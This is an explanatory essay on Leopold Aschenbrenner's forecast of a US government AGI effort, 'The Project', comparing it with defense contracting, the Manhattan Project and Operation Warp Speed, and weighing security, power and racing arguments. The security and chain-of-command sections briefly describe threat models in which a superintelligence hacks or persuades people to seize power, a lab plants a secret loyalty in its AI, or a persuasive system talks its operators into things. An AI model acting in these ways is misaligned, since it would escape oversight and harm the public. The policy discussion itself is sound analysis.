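# Frontier AI labs as defense contractors: Leopold Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

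## What is "The Project", and what would the labs become under it?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running the effort to build the most powerful AI systems, which he called "The Project". It would aim first for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people, including AI research, and then for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Private companies lead this work today, and those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Aschenbrenner expected them to stay companies, more or less, and to work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

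Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated at the top of his class at Columbia at 19, and worked for the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the crypto founder Sam Bankman-Fried, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. He then joined the OpenAI team working on ways to control AI smarter than its makers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, according to Goldman (2025), *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into...*. He blames a memo he wrote about the company's weak security; OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his exit. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released with the essays, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company also held against him a conversation in which he had argued to someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project.

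He now also has a financial stake in the labs. His hedge fund nearly failed in July 2026 but survived with about $10 billion, according to Roytburg's *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (2026). In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put the fund's stake in Anthropic at an estimated $5 billion.

### The predicted sequence

*IV. The Project*, the chapter of Situational Awareness on the government effort, comes just before the closing remarks and depends on the earlier essays. The opening essays extend the trends in computing power and algorithms and arrive at AGI around 2027. Aschenbrenner then expects an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems take over AI research. On his figures, the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers could do perhaps ten years' work in one, and superintelligence follows within a year or a few. Two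 later essays give the state its motive. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he accuses the companies of treating security as an afterthought, so that China could get a trained model by copying its weights, the file of numbers that makes it up. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Most of the case for The Project rests on these claims, so a reader who thinks AGI is decades off has little reason to expect it. Aschenbrenner allows that ordinary regulation might do if AI develops more slowly.

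Aschenbrenner's scenario starts with a series of surprises. By 2025 or 2026, AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028, the labs are training models on clusters (data centers full of linked AI chips) that cost $100 billion or more, and the resulting agents start to automate software engineering and other office work. He expects most people to overlook the trend lines and react only when the change is obvious, as they did in March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from dismissing Covid to shutting down, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP.

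Aschenbrenner expects a real scare along the way, perhaps from an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon or one that hacks critical systems on its own. He also thinks it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs will help trigger The Project.

Aschenbrenner expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and officials to begin asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. In his scenario, the leading labs then quickly merge, "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic allies join. The core research team of a few hundred people moves to a secure location. In the interview, he grants that companies could conceivably pay for a trillion-dollar cluster themselves, but he thinks it would be tough and that the government would have to step in to get it done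 fast. He dates the start to "late 26/27/28", a range of about two years, and expects the intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to exist by 2030. He does not expect any of this to go smoothly, and writes that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted".

If everyone survives, the companies would then return to civilian business. The government would keep the military uses for itself and enforce safety rules, while the firms in the consortium and others developed civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Patel was not convinced by this step. He asked who the companies would sell to if they already had robot factories and a lead of decades, and needed nothing from the rest of society. Aschenbrenner replied that economic distribution was a separate issue, and that he didn't know the answer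 but it would "be rough."

### The contractor passage

Situational Awareness spends one paragraph on what the labs would become. Aschenbrenner writes that The Project need not be "literal nationalization", with the military employing lab researchers, though he adds that "it might!" He expects "a more suave orchestration", in which the labs' relationship with the Pentagon might look like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Perhaps the big cloud companies, the labs and the government would set up a joint venture through "defense contracting or similar", making the effort "functionally a project of the national security state". The labs might agree to merge in roughly the spirit in which they agreed to White House safety commitments in 2023. He calls the details "a story for another day".

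Boeing and a joint venture are different arrangements, though the paragraph treats them as the same. Boeing is a prime contractor, which means it holds contracts directly with the government and is responsible for the whole system it delivers. It also has its own shareholders, an airliner business, and a competitor in Lockheed Martin. In a joint venture, the partners put people and assets into a shared enterprise, and someone has to decide how much each partner owns and who has the final say. Aschenbrenner leaves both questions open.

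His use of "nationalization" is also a little odd. The word normally means transferring private companies or assets to state ownership, but his example is about who employs the researchers. The state could own a lab that keeps a civilian staff, or investors could own a lab whose researchers work inside a military facility, and it isn't clear which of these he would count as nationalization.

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner adds the qualification that private companies help make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. By that standard, he writes, the main version of his plan is "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. The contrast only makes sense if companies, or a body they partly run, would possess the finished system. They would then have a much larger role than Boeing, which delivers bombers for the Air Force to fly.

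In another footnote, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's key officials. Congress and the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he doesn't want that lack of oversight repeated.

Aschenbrenner spoke more loosely with Patel, and sometimes more bluntly. He began with a spectrum: nationalization, a public-private partnership, something like a defense contractor relationship, or a government project that absorbs all the people. Later he said flatly that it "will look like a joint venture between cloud providers, labs, and the government". When Patel worried that the effort would become part of the military, Aschenbrenner asked whether Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's secretive aircraft design division, was part of the military. He added "They call the shots", but didn't make clear who "they" were. A few minutes later he said the same companies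 would do the work, either "just contracting with the government" or "DPA'd so all their compute goes to the government".

The DPA is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Giving up all its computing power would affect a lab much more than having to fill government orders first, and would probably leave it with little ordinary business while the order lasted.

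Aschenbrenner does use the word "nationalize". He told Patel, "Ideally, you nationalize early enough to lock stuff down," but added that he expected it to happen rather late. Patel then described a trip to Washington, where policy people first told him that nationalizing anything is very hard, then conceded, when he brought up superintelligence, that it probably would be nationalized. Aschenbrenner called this "the short summary of my post". The Boeing line is therefore a poor guide to his position, because it is one of several illustrations and he hedged it with "might".

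### Ownership, direction and number

Who owns the labs, who directs their work, and how many AGI projects exist are separate questions, although "contractor" sounds like an answer to all three. For example, a privately owned lab could need an official's permission for every training run, and rival labs could merge without government involvement.

The table below gives the most natural reading of each arrangement. Aschenbrenner does not specify most of the entries himself. The last row is Patel's preference, in which many companies would keep competing but a lab would have to talk to the national security adviser before its next big training run.

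| Arrangement | Who owns the labs | Who directs the work | How many projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, as with Boeing | Shareholders | Government sets the requirements, managers run the work | Several, unless the government picks one |
| Joint venture | Unclear, perhaps shared | Officials and companies together | One |
| Compute commandeered under the DPA | Shareholders | Government decides what the chips are for | One or several |
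| Nationalization | The state | Government | Probably one |
| Consultation before big training runs | Shareholders | Companies, with officials looking over their shoulder | Several |

Ownership seems to matter least to Aschenbrenner. He writes that the effort will be "integrally a defense project", whether "nominally private or not". His best guess is that it will stay largely private, but he would not be very surprised to be wrong.

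He is much firmer about who will be in charge. The government will be "at the helm", with a chain of command in place of what he calls random CEOs. Its authority would extend to decisions inside the lab. In one of his examples, the safety measurements on a new system are ambiguous and delaying the next training run by three months might help, but according to the latest intelligence, China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants someone in a public chain of command to decide what to do. Yet he also told Patel that companies "will play that leading role", and compared the arrangement to Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid vaccine program, in which private firms made the vaccines. These statements are consistent if the companies do the engineering while officials decide how fast to go and what to do with the result, which is probably what he means, though he never quite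 says so.

Aschenbrenner envisions the American AGI projects merging into a single effort at the frontier. This centralization could happen under any kind of ownership. The comparison with Boeing fits worst here, because the Pentagon buys aircraft from both Boeing and Lockheed Martin and has never needed them to become one company. Other AI work would continue outside the merged project. He expects Google to keep commercial clusters, and he likes the idea of companies such as Meta releasing open models that lag two years behind.

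Patel doubted that merging rival research teams would speed anything up. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google, which had combined its two AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, with some mess but good results. Patel answered that Google was one company, and that its merger came much earlier in the process. Patel's argument was stronger. Aschenbrenner also suggested doing the first stage of training with one lab's code and chips and the next stage with another's. That addresses the software but doesn't answer the question Patel had just asked about who decides when the teams disagree.

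### Prediction and recommendation

Aschenbrenner says he is mostly making a forecast. "My main claim is not normative, but descriptive," he writes near the start of the chapter, and in a heading near the end he calls The Project inevitable but leaves open whether it will be good. In the interview he said he had "very mixed feelings" about a government project. Someone can expect the state to take over and still dread it, and many of the arguments against government control are not evidence that it won't happen.

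Aschenbrenner has expressed three quite different levels of confidence. He describes the outcome as inevitable in the heading, but he told Patel it was "reasonably likely". In *V. Parting Thoughts* of Situational Awareness, he presents the whole series as the "single most likely scenario" for the decade and says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong. This last position is the most careful, and it is compatible with a better than even chance that events go some other way.

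He also makes many recommendations. One section of the chapter, "Why The Project is the only way", concludes that "of the options we have, The Project is the only sane one". His reasons concern security, safety and the chain of command, and they are reasons for wanting government control as much as for expecting it. He writes that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", because officials will need a couple of years to secure the labs and build a working merged one. He also proposes the Senate confirmations and the offer to share peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own superintelligence programs. In the closing chapter he presents a creed, "AGI Realism", whose tenets include that America must lead and that American labs must put the national interest first.

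His critics think there is even less difference between his forecast and advocacy. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, rejects the word "descriptive" for his account and calls it "performative". It argues that by telling the story as one of national survival, he makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures.

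The charge has some merit, because the essays reached people who could act on them. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed them around. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Goldman that he had pictured a general reading the document and saying "This requires action." But being read doesn't show that the essays influenced policy. Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to act mainly because of frightening demonstrations and Chinese espionage, which could prompt a response even if no one in Washington had read him.

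## Do the historical precedents fit?

In the essays and the interview, Aschenbrenner supports his forecast by comparing The Project to the Manhattan Project, Boeing's bombers, Lockheed's Skunk Works and Operation Warp Speed, usually in a sentence or two. Private companies worked for the state in every case, but the terms differed so much that the comparisons imply different futures for the labs.

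### How a defense contractor works

The Pentagon buys its major weapons from prime contractors, which hire subcontractors for much of the work. Nicastro (2024), in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a background report for Congress, describes this market as a monopsony, a market with effectively one buyer. The president and the military decide what they need, and Congress approves the funding, mostly one year at a time. A company can spend years developing a weapon that works and still sell none. It also can't sell the weapon freely abroad, because the U.S. government regulates those sales. Nicastro cites studies that put average profit margins at about 7% to 13%.

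Contractors own most of their factories, but the government owns some plants and pays companies to run them. These government-owned plants still make most of the military's conventional ammunition and explosives.

The government's rights to a design depend mainly on who paid to develop it. The company normally keeps ownership and licenses the design to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property and Technical Data in DOD Acquisitions* (2022). If federal money covered all the development, officials can use the technical data as they like, including by giving it to a competitor. If the company paid for everything, it can usually stop them from passing the data on, apart from what they need to install, operate and maintain the item. If both paid, the government may share the data for defense purposes, such as inviting a rival to bid for the next batch,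 but not for commercial ones. The law generally bars officials from demanding that a company give up its rights. If the same logic applied to model weights, a lab that had trained its model with investors' money would start from a strong position.

Classified work also requires key staff to hold security clearances and the company to maintain secure facilities. Clearances shrink the pool of people a contractor can hire, according to the White House's *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base* (2026). That would probably hurt a frontier lab more than it hurts Lockheed, because the labs recruit worldwide. Aschenbrenner expects much tighter rules, with constant monitoring, work inside sealed facilities and less freedom to leave.

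The government can also restrict how a contractor uses its money. A recent executive order forbids major contractors to buy back shares or pay dividends at the expense of faster deliveries and more production capacity.

The US government has even asked contractors to merge. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, invited about two dozen executives to dinner at the Pentagon and warned them that military budgets were heading for "a new low plateau", as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts. People in the industry call the dinner the Last Supper. The Pentagon then encouraged mergers and reimbursed some of the costs, and by the early 2000s the number of major prime contractors had fallen from 51 to 5.

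These mergers are an imperfect precedent for labs that merge "voluntarily", because they took about a decade and still left five companies. The executives also had a strong reason to go along, since their main customer was about to spend much less. OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of customers besides the government, so a similar dinner would put less pressure on them. Opinions differ on whether the mergers were a good idea. In 2022 the Pentagon complained that it depended on too few suppliers, while some analysts say nobody has shown that the mergers raised its costs.

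The Last Supper also shifted defense work toward specialized companies. Before it, firms with both military and civilian business received roughly two-thirds of the money for major weapons, according to the White House. Today 60% goes to companies that specialize in defense. A frontier lab with a Pentagon contract would have both kinds of business, so it would look more like the earlier contractors.

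### The bomb

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner draws a lesson about timing from the Manhattan Project. He recalls that Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible bomb in 1939, but little happened for two years. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding. In 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was coming, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expects officials to be just as slow to act on AGI, until enough scientists tell them it is close.

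The chronology is about right, and it shows that a government can hesitate for two years and then spend heavily. But the United States entered the Second World War that same month, and scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Without an enemy, a growing consensus among AI researchers might not have the same effect, which helps explain why Chinese espionage is so important in Aschenbrenner's scenario.

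The Army ran the Manhattan Project, built its secret cities and secured its sites, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. The government owned the big plants, and companies operated them. DuPont was a contractor, but on very different terms from Boeing's. It built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and gave up any patents.

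In the AI equivalent, the government would own the data center and the weights and pay OpenAI or Google to run them. This may be the natural arrangement for the core team at its secure location, but it would take away most of what makes a lab valuable to its investors.

The funding also differs, because only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner puts the peak cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year in today's economy. Investors had committed roughly that much a year to Stargate, a single group of OpenAI data centers, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He may still be right that a trillion-dollar cluster would strain private finance, but the labs have already raised money on a scale that once required funding from Congress.

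### The bomber

Boeing suits Aschenbrenner's argument better, because it stayed a private company and later did well in the civilian market. He writes that its B-29 was the most expensive defense research and development project of the Second World War, and cost more than the Manhattan Project. The usual figures, about $3 billion for the B-29 and $2 billion for the bomb, support the cost comparison. But the B-29 figure includes the construction of nearly 4,000 aircraft, so "research and development" is too narrow a label. Most of the bomb money also went into building and running plants.

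In World War II, the Army wanted a bomber with a very long range, and Boeing designed the B-29. To get enough of them, the government had Bell and Martin build the plane too. This is an interesting precedent for The Project that Aschenbrenner doesn't mention, because rival firms worked from one company's design without merging and returned to their own business after the war. But this was easier than merging research teams, since Boeing remained in charge of the design.

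The 707 airliner entered service in 1958, 13 years after the war, and Boeing had risked about $16 million of its own money on the prototype. Aschenbrenner is right that the company had learned to build large jets from its B-47 and B-52 bombers. But a bomber and an airliner are separate machines, so the Air Force could keep all the B-52s while Boeing sold 707s to any airline. With AI, the same model might write marketing emails for one customer and hack into a power grid for another. The government could let companies sell the first use and forbid the second, as Aschenbrenner suggests, but it would be relying on software safeguards, and misuse of a model is much harder to detect than the sale of a bomber.

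### Skunk Works and Warp Speed

Lockheed's Skunk Works dates from 1943, and in the 1950s it built the U-2 spy plane for the CIA. Its engineers had unusual freedom over how to build the plane, while President Eisenhower personally approved flights over the Soviet Union. This division of control is a reasonable model for The Project's core team. It is a weaker model for the labs' commercial business, because Lockheed never had to withdraw the U-2 from paying customers.

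Patel said that the government had botched most of its response to Covid, and that Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine program, worked because the private sector led it. Aschenbrenner replied that The Project "will look closer to Operation Warp Speed" and stressed the government's advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

In 2020 the US government paid for vaccine trials and factories, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It backed several competing companies because of that uncertainty. Pfizer accepted an order for doses but turned down money for development. The companies kept ownership of their vaccines and sold them around the world.

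Operation Warp Speed was nearly the opposite of the effort Aschenbrenner describes. The government didn't force Pfizer and Moderna to merge, and it didn't move their scientists to the desert. Its most useful contribution was guaranteed demand, and the AI labs already have demand. If The Project were like Warp Speed, there would be several projects, and the officials at the top would have much less say over what happened inside them.

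| Precedent | Who owned the plants | Who directed the work | How many firms | Civilian sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Government | The Army | Several, under one command | None during the war |
| B-29 | Partly government | The Army set requirements, Boeing led the design | Three built the plane | None; the 707 followed in 1958 |
| Skunk Works (U-2) | Mainly Lockheed | Lockheed designed, the government chose the missions | One | None |
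| Operation Warp Speed | Mainly the companies | Companies, with public money and orders | Several rivals | Worldwide |

Copying Warp Speed would disrupt a frontier lab least, since it could sell the government computing power and models while keeping its other customers. It could also run a Skunk Works by putting some cleared staff in a secure building. In both cases, its rivals would keep operating. A single merged effort under a chain of command is much closer to the Manhattan Project, and the government would have to buy or commandeer a large part of the business to create one, because it doesn't have enough leverage as a customer. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nine AI companies together had a little over $5.8 billion earmarked for defense work in the last fiscal year, which is small beside the commercial revenue that Aschenbrenner expected by now.

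### Is AGI more like a bomb or like electricity?

In July 2024 a writer on the EA Forum accepted Aschenbrenner's main premises, that investment will soar, AGI will follow, and no military will be able to compete without it, but rejected his conclusion. The writer argued that electricity also spread fast, gave a huge advantage to the countries that had it, and became essential to every tank and missile, yet there was no Manhattan Project for it. Private companies did most of the work, as they did with steel, explosives, computing and the internet, and the government became a customer, often not the largest one.

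The proposed explanation is that a country can protect its military lead without owning everything that goes into a weapon. Anyone with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the right engineers. The government therefore guards only the last few steps of production. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of the supply chain and is the only customer. Aschenbrenner himself compares AGI secrets to the blueprints of the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, and private suppliers make many of the parts for both.

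Whether this works for AGI depends on how much someone has to add to a trained model before it is useful as a weapon. The EA Forum writer took the evidence from Aschenbrenner's own essays, which describe the models of the time as "hobbled". GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs. Devin, a coding agent built from a model and added tools, solved 14% to 23%. A company could therefore make a distinctive product from a model that its competitors could also use. The military could do the same, with secret data and tools that it already knows how to protect. The writer conceded that if AGI turned out to be a single machine that could carry out any task on command, Aschenbrenner would be right and governments would fight to keep it from everyone else.

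Some of the examples are weaker than they look. The government built its own explosives plants in the Second World War because private industry couldn't expand enough, as Nicastro notes, and it still owns such plants today. Computing did stay private, but the Pentagon's research agency developed the early internet, and military orders in the 1950s and 1960s helped chipmakers improve their methods and expand. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it. These cases still don't save Aschenbrenner's argument, because even when the state was deeply involved, it rarely took over a whole industry.

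Readers on the EA Forum and LessWrong gave a better reply by asking which step a rival would find hardest to copy. One LessWrong commenter, who worked at an AI startup, said that a few engineers there had built effective tools around a model in a few months. The chips and the enormous training run are much harder to reproduce than such tools, but a thief who gets the weights can skip the training run. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that copying the file would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access.

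The Devin example is also less convincing now. The agents of 2026 need far less added tooling than GPT-4 did, because the labs now train models to plan, use a computer and correct their own mistakes. More of what makes an agent useful is therefore in the weights, and stolen weights are closer to a finished product. This makes AGI less like electricity than it seemed in 2024. The comparison still partly holds, because a stolen model needs a lot of chips to run on, and an army needs intelligence about its targets and a way into the enemy's networks before it can do much with it.

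So the weights need protection, but that alone doesn't make The Project necessary. Officials could require vetted staff and hardened data centers at several private labs, and let them go on selling to the public. Another LessWrong commenter imagined a similar bargain, in which the government helps with network security and gets a say in decisions. Aschenbrenner doubts that any company could keep its weights safe once Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority, and he thinks only the government can provide the necessary infrastructure. He may be right, but the government could protect the labs without owning them or forcing them to merge.

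### Customers before contracts

Patel's other objection to the nuclear comparison was that civilian nuclear power came about a decade after the bomb, while the uses of AI all arrive at once. Aschenbrenner answered that everything took a long time then. A 1946 law also delayed civilian nuclear power by giving the federal government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, and companies couldn't own a reactor until Congress changed the rules in 1954. The monopoly was easy to impose because no business depended on nuclear power yet. A similar monopoly on frontier AI would take a product away from people who already use it and cut off revenue that helps pay for the next cluster.

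Patel also asked Aschenbrenner to imagine that the country suddenly had 100 million more people like the mathematician John von Neumann. Patel thought this would generally be a good thing, and that nobody would talk about nationalizing them. Aschenbrenner thought people would worry a lot, and compared it to the rise of China multiplied by 100 and happening in a very short time. Their underlying disagreement was about speed. If the change takes decades, the precedent of electricity looks much better, as Aschenbrenner more or less admits.

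Another EA Forum critic, who sees no evidence that AGI is near, objected that the Manhattan Project was an organized attempt to build a weapon, while thousands of people in universities and companies around the world study AI, and much of their work has obvious commercial value. The number of researchers does not rule out the comparison, because physicists in several countries were working on nuclear fission in 1939, and many of them ignored appeals for secrecy. The field narrowed when the next step required gigantic plants. Aschenbrenner expects the cost of training to narrow AI development in the same way, leaving two or three leading developers.

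The commercial point is harder to answer. The Army recruited many of its physicists from universities, and no investors stood to lose when they left for Los Alamos. The people The Project would need already work for companies that pay them extremely well, and those companies have shareholders and customers who would want a say.

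## Would a government-led project be safer than private labs?

Most of Aschenbrenner's critics agree with him that the labs have poor security, answer to too few people and have strong reasons to rush. They disagree about whether the government would do better, and whether it would need to merge the labs to do so.

### Security

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary. An American lab's safety rules achieve little once another country has stolen the model, because everyone then depends on how careful that country is. He would have the intelligence agencies protect the model weights and the government guard the data centers.

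*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) provides the most detailed support for his worry. Over 12 months, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces and intelligence personnel, lab researchers and data center builders. They also toured a roughly $2 billion data center with former special forces operators. One operator described a way to destroy a key component for less than $20,000, and the site's security chief estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. Protecting the facility against this attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

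Harris and Harris also conclude that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. This claim is harder to assess than the data center attack because it rests largely on anonymous insiders and on the reasonable assumption that a capable spy agency has already exploited weak defenses. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the company understood the risk but didn't care, since better security would slow it down and the government would impose at most a minor penalty. He was guessing about his old employer's motives, but if he was right, a credible threat of punishment might improve security a lot without a government takeover.

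Some of the security fixes do need the government. Harris and Harris report that several teams have studied whether existing data centers can be upgraded to resist attacks by a determined state, and have tentatively concluded that they can't. New buildings would have to block attackers from reading a computer's electromagnetic signals, but even a company that can pay for such a building can't look up the standards for doing this, because they are classified.

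Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note comparing one merged project with several separate ones, accepts that the government has a role in security but questions the need for a merger. Officials could secure several labs, or set strict standards and let the companies work out how to meet them. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend, but it would also be a more tempting target, and serious attacks might begin before its defenses were ready. Forethought expects a merger to work better against weaker thieves than against China, which would have the means and the motive to keep trying.

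LessWrong readers replied that security would be only as good as that of the weakest lab, and that more labs mean more people who can leak. This argument is strong if the labs are at a similar stage, but much weaker if the careless one is a year behind. Another reader argued that the severity of attacks would depend mainly on how capable the models were, not on how many projects there were. Harris and Harris similarly expect sabotage to be just as likely if private companies are the ones approaching superintelligence, so keeping the labs separate wouldn't avoid the heavier attacks.

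Harris and Harris want much better protection for the existing labs whether or not a national project goes ahead. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several labs, but they admit they aren't security experts.

### Who gives the orders?

Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. The head wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. He also worries that an unvetted employee could misuse the system without anyone noticing.

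Aschenbrenner calls his alternative "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century writer who trusted institutions that had survived long use. He argues that the US military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, but that laws, courts and officers' duty to refuse illegal orders restrain it. But he says the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

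One LessWrong commenter doubted that a lab could stage a coup as easily as Aschenbrenner suggests, and asked whether Los Alamos could have done it in 1945. The scientists there depended on uranium plants they didn't run, and the Army guarded the site. A modern lab depends on outside suppliers for chips and electricity, and would need time to build drones or other weapons. Another commenter answered that a superintelligence wouldn't need an army if it could hack or persuade the right people. Nobody knows how quickly it could do that, so the first commenter's objection makes Aschenbrenner's scenario less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

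Patel's more damaging objection was that any capability that lets a chief executive seize power would let a president do it too. He thought American institutions had nearly broken several times, and that their survival didn't prove the risk was low, any more than 80 years without a nuclear war proves that nuclear weapons are safe. He also considered nationalization irreversible, so he wanted to wait for better evidence about how fast AI would develop. Aschenbrenner replied that the institutions had held, and that trusting a private executive was the crazier bet. Patel granted that he would worry about private control if one company were a year ahead of the others. By the end he said he was "somewhat on the way there."

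Another LessWrong commenter argued that the long record of American institutions might be a poor guide. People in government have their own ambitions, and they behave tolerably because they can block one another. If one office gets a power that nobody else can resist, we can't infer much from the past 200 years about what happens next. An official with an obedient superintelligence might be able to seize the capital without the thousands of cooperating soldiers a general would need.

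Aschenbrenner proposes training the AIs to follow the Constitution, so that they refuse unlawful orders as a good officer would. This is sensible, but someone outside the chain of command would have to be able to check the training. Harris and Harris worry that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They also found that nuclear command is an incomplete model. The operator of a nuclear weapon has roughly two decisions, where to aim and whether to launch, whereas an AI's user can ask it for almost anything. A project would need some way to approve requests and to stop a very persuasive system from talking its operators into things.

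Forethought's main objection to a merger also concerns power. Rival labs have the expertise to spot misconduct, such as a competitor giving its AI a secret loyalty to one person, and a reason to report it. Competition also pushes each company to sell its best systems widely, which keeps the rest of society from falling far behind. A merged project could have rules that served the same purposes, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But the people in charge could later drop those rules, while a company that stops selling its best product loses customers to its rivals.

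*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a government-led merger of the labs less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the merger should happen. Under her proposal, Congress would empower a board of technical experts to block the training of new models. Staff would have a protected way to dissent, and both staff and leadership could trigger an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risks weren't also the ones assessing them.

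These are good safeguards, but Forethought asks what would make a project obey them once it has enormous power, and no board convincingly solves that problem. The safeguards would be most useful early on. Congress could also give a similar board authority over private labs, so it is hard to count the board as an advantage of merging them. Aschenbrenner argues strongly against leaving superintelligence to an unsupervised executive, but his case against having several companies under public supervision is much weaker.

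### Could one project afford to slow down?

Aschenbrenner expects competing labs to rush through the intelligence explosion, because a lab that stopped to check its systems would fall behind. A single project well ahead of China could "spend some of our lead" on safety, though he says he isn't confident a government project would be competent.

Forethought points out that races within the West should be considered separately from the race with China. Merging the labs would remove most of the racing within the West, although teams inside the project might still compete. But regulation could also restrain labs that stay separate, and competition sometimes improves safety. Companies look for flaws in each other's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

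Merging the labs could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Combining all the West's chips might lengthen it and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. Even if the lead did grow, politicians who had created the project to beat China could find it hard to justify a pause.

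That last problem has precedents. The EA Forum essay that called his forecast "performative" notes that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed, and that Americans feared a nonexistent "missile gap" during the Cold War. Security officials can believe they are in a close race when they are far ahead, and a country won't use its lead if it doesn't know it has one.

It is also unclear how much a few extra months would help. A LessWrong blogger who went over a draft critique with Aschenbrenner found that a central disagreement was the difficulty of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Both thought that everyone would lose if a country pushed ahead without solving it, but Aschenbrenner is much more optimistic that researchers can solve it, partly with the help of AI. The blogger argues that Aschenbrenner's plan works only in a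 narrow range of cases, because the project doesn't need the extra months if alignment is easy, and racing to get them adds danger, while a few months aren't enough if alignment is very hard. The blogger expects it to be very hard, and wrote that either of them would change many of his conclusions if he adopted the other's view of the difficulty.

This disagreement also affects Forethought's verdict that merging the labs is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and says a higher estimate could reverse the verdict. It would also reconsider if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation couldn't restrain the Western labs, if China turned out not to speed up, or if someone designed checks that a powerful project couldn't ignore. It is more confident that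 the question is open than that its answer is right. It also thinks the difference between a good merged project and a bad one is larger than the difference between having one project and several.

The best counterargument from LessWrong compares AI development to drawing balls from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned AIs. If one bad draw could be catastrophic, fewer draws would be safer. For example, if each project independently had a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one of five projects would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

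The calculation assumes that the projects are independent and that merging them wouldn't change the 5%. But the labs use similar methods, so they might all fail or all succeed together. A single rushed, secretive project with a 25% chance of disaster would also be worse than five careful ones, and it would train many models, each adding another chance of disaster. Still, Forethought's original analysis left out part of this point, and the point matters more the likelier one thinks misalignment is.

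### Would The Project create the race?

Aschenbrenner's critics also argue that his plan would make the rivalry with China more dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that if China saw an American project getting close, it might attack the data centers before the project was finished, because a system that could defeat its nuclear deterrent would threaten the survival of the Chinese state.

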